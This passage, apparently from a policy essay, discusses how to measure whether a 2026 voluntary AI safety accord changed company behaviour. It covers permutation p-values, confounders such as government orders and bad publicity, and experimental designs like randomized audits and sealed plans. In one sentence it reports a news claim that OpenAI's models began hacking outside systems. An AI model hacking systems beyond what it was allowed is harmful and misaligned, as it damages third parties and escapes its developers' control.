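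Adding non-signers quickly lowers the smallest possible p-value. With six signers and six non-signers, there are 924 possible groupings. But four of the added companies would have to come from outside the small group of frontier developers, and a tiny p-value from a poor comparison shows only that the two groups differ.

Even the 1/28 figure depends on a generous assumption, that every grouping was equally likely, as if the six signatories had been chosen at random. Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord and that it went to a group of invited executives. A p-value of 1/28, or about 0.036, would therefore be evidence against chance as an explanation for the gap, but not against selection.

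### Other causes in the same months

The study has to deal with several confounders, and they differ in which companies they affect.

President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company that arranged outside testing for that purpose might have an evaluator by December even without the accord. Researchers can't easily account for this, because they can't tell which companies the order affected most. Fortune (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, and that the process may be classified.

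The same Lawfare analysis reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. This may have given Anthropic a stronger reason than any pledge to show the government that it had good controls. Difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only one signatory. Researchers could repeat the analysis without Anthropic, but five signers and two non-signers can be grouped in only 21 ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.048.

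Signatories also received most of the bad publicity. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So OpenAI might have strengthened its safety team that winter whether or not it had signed.

Laws are less of a problem. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply to large developers whether or not they signed the accord, so much of their effect should cancel out in the comparison. Some will remain, because companies differ in which models they sell in Europe and whether they have joined the EU Code.

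In early December many of the same firms also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for the "responsible development" of AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted them after King Charles III invited developers to Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the signatories. The talks began about two months earlier, so they took up roughly two-thirds of the time between the accord and its first deadlines. But the principles are broad, and are unlikely to be the reason a company hired an auditor by December 31. Companies agree to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control, and LaCasse mentions no dates. The principles could distort a study of general attitudes to safety more, and because Microsoft signed them, they might make Microsoft look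 more like the six.

The task force is harder to classify. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October it had told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This pressure is a confounder if the government would have applied it without the accord, but part of the accord's effect if it grew out of the accord. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump spoke at the signing about appointing a committee to watch over the enterprise, which supports the view that the pressure grew out of the accord. The plan could define the effect as the combined effect of the accord and its follow-up, which is easier to estimate than the effect of the signatures alone.

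Without the accord, the companies might have faced a government rule. In May 2026, according to Semafor, Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded the White House to put an order on AI oversight on hold, while OpenAI supported the order. Two of the three later signed the accord. If the accord replaced stricter oversight, the signatories might have done more without it. Comparing them with Microsoft and Amazon would not reveal this, because the oversight would have covered those two companies as well.

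### Inviting companies in random order

Most of these problems come from the way companies joined. The organizers of a later round could remove much of the selection bias by listing eligible companies and inviting them in random order. Companies invited early and late would then differ only by chance, and both groups would face the same laws and headlines. Zuckerberg called the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to", so a second round is conceivable.

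Some invited companies will refuse, so the researchers should compare everyone invited early with everyone still waiting. Suppose there are 20 companies. Ten get an invitation now and eight of them sign, while the other ten wait six months. Before the second group's turn, 7 of the first ten have an external auditor, against 3 of those waiting. The effect of the invitation is 40 percentage points. If an invitation matters only by leading a company to sign, the whole effect comes from the eight that signed:

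effect of signing = (70% − 30%) / (80% − 0%) = 50 percentage points

This is the effect on companies that sign when asked. Chance alone would still produce a gap of at least 40 points in the expected direction about one time in 11.

Researchers have used this design in several voluntary programs. In 2008 far more people wanted public health insurance in Oregon than the state could pay for, so it drew names from a waiting list of about 90,000 and let the winners apply. Only about 30% of the winners enrolled, but because the draw was random, economists could still estimate how insurance affected those who did. In Michigan, Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram randomly chose households for an intensive campaign promoting free home insulation. Participation rose from under 1% to only about 6%, and a study provides much less information when so few people accept.

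Experiments can work with few companies if researchers measure them often. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues offered free management consulting to plants owned by 17 Indian textile firms, chose at random which plants got the full program, and collected data on them over many weeks. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. The researchers used permutation tests because the sample was small. Most of the firms they first approached declined to take part, so the result may not apply to reluctant firms.

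Inviting companies in random order would cost almost no money, but half of them would join later, and if the pledge works, their models would be less safe in the meantime. A government would also find it hard to explain why it had invited OpenAI and not Google. Trump wanted the leading companies in one room on one day, and some of the executives had helped write the text. Companies might also object if signing first brings good publicity or extra scrutiny. Those waiting would read about the pledge in the news and might start preparing, which would shrink the measured effect. Random order therefore seems more practical for smaller developers in a second round than for the six largest in a first.

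### Randomly timed reminders, audits and deadlines

Organizers who won't randomize which companies sign can still randomize when they send reminders. The task force could remind each company of its promises on a randomly chosen date and see whether announcements follow. Dean Karlan and colleagues sent reminders to randomly chosen bank customers in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines who had opened accounts to save towards a goal. The reminders raised savings by about 6%. A reminder costs almost nothing, and companies would find it hard to object to one. But the result would show only whether companies forget or postpone their promises, which is probably not the main problem for a firm with a large legal department.

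Randomly timed audits would show more. If an auditor visited the six companies in random order, one a month, there would be 720 possible orders, and the smallest possible p-value would fall to about 0.001. Researchers could measure conduct, such as how quickly staff repair known faults, before and after each company's visit, and compare it with conduct at companies still waiting. This would estimate the effect of an audit on companies that have signed, but not the effect of signing.

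The nearest precedent is a study of legally required audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected plants for a new system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The accord has each company hire its own auditor, much like Gujarat's old system, which worked badly.

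Audits are expensive, though, and auditors need both technical skill and permission to see secret systems. A company might refuse a visit because it could fall in the week of a product launch, or because a bad report could become evidence in a lawsuit. All the companies may also improve if they know an auditor could arrive at any time. That would be good for safety, but researchers would then find little difference between visited and unvisited companies.

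Staggered deadlines are simpler. The White House gave all six companies the same dates, so researchers can't compare companies that had reached a deadline with companies that hadn't. If it had randomly assigned three companies a deadline of December 31 and given the other three until March 31, researchers could have checked in January whether the deadline made a difference. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05. Mexico staggered the start of its cash-transfer program Progresa on a much larger scale in the late 1990s, beginning payments in 320 randomly chosen communities and in 186 others about a year and a half later. That delay was easier to defend because the government couldn't have reached everyone at once.

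Companies would complain about unequal dates, and the three with more time might look like favorites. The organizers could avoid this by giving every company the same two deadlines, in December and March, and tossing a coin for each company to decide whether the auditor or the roadmap came first. Six coin tosses have 64 possible outcomes, so the smallest possible p-value would fall to about 0.016. However, some companies would hire their auditor three months later than they otherwise might. Like any staggered schedule, this one would measure how the deadline affects when companies act, and a company that meets its deadline might have acted a few months later without one.

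### Sealed statements of existing plans

None of these designs would show directly what a company had intended to do before it signed. The organizers could ask each company to write down, before it sees the final text of a pledge, the safety measures it already plans for the next year, with dates, budgets and the names of those responsible. The company would give this statement to a neutral party, who would open it once the deadlines had passed. To make later changes detectable, the company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a word.

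If Meta's sealed plan included an external auditor by January, the accord deserves little credit for that auditor. If the plan had none and Meta hired one in December, Meta changed its plans in between, and the accord would be a leading possible cause, along with lawsuits and government pressure. The statements would separate new measures from old plans without identifying what caused the new ones. They need no comparison group, which makes them the most practical option for six companies.

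The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, under which developers of clean-energy and similar projects could voluntarily apply for carbon credits, adopted a related rule in 2008. Developers had to notify the authorities within six months of starting a project that they intended to seek credits. The rule was meant to exclude projects whose owners thought of the credits only later and would clearly have gone ahead without them. It could identify such projects, but giving notice on time didn't prove that a developer needed the money.

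AI companies would have a similar incentive to misstate their plans. A company that wants the pledge to look effective can leave planned measures out of its statement, and one that dislikes outside pressure can list measures it has barely discussed. Budgets, job advertisements and board minutes from the same months would reveal some of these misstatements. Collecting the statements before the terms of the pledge are known would also help, because companies couldn't yet tailor their stated plans to those terms.

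Writing a statement might take a few days of staff time, but the legal risk is a bigger obstacle. The plaintiffs in the class action against OpenAI, for example, would be interested in a dated list of safety measures that it had considered and postponed. Companies selling shares would also worry about lawsuits from investors. Organizers may be just as reluctant, since the statements could reveal that the signatories had promised the president only what they already planned to do. As a compromise, the neutral party could publish only totals, such as how many of the 30 company-promise pairs were already planned. Microsoft and Amazon could also file statements without signing the commitment, which would show what two close rivals had planned for the same winter.
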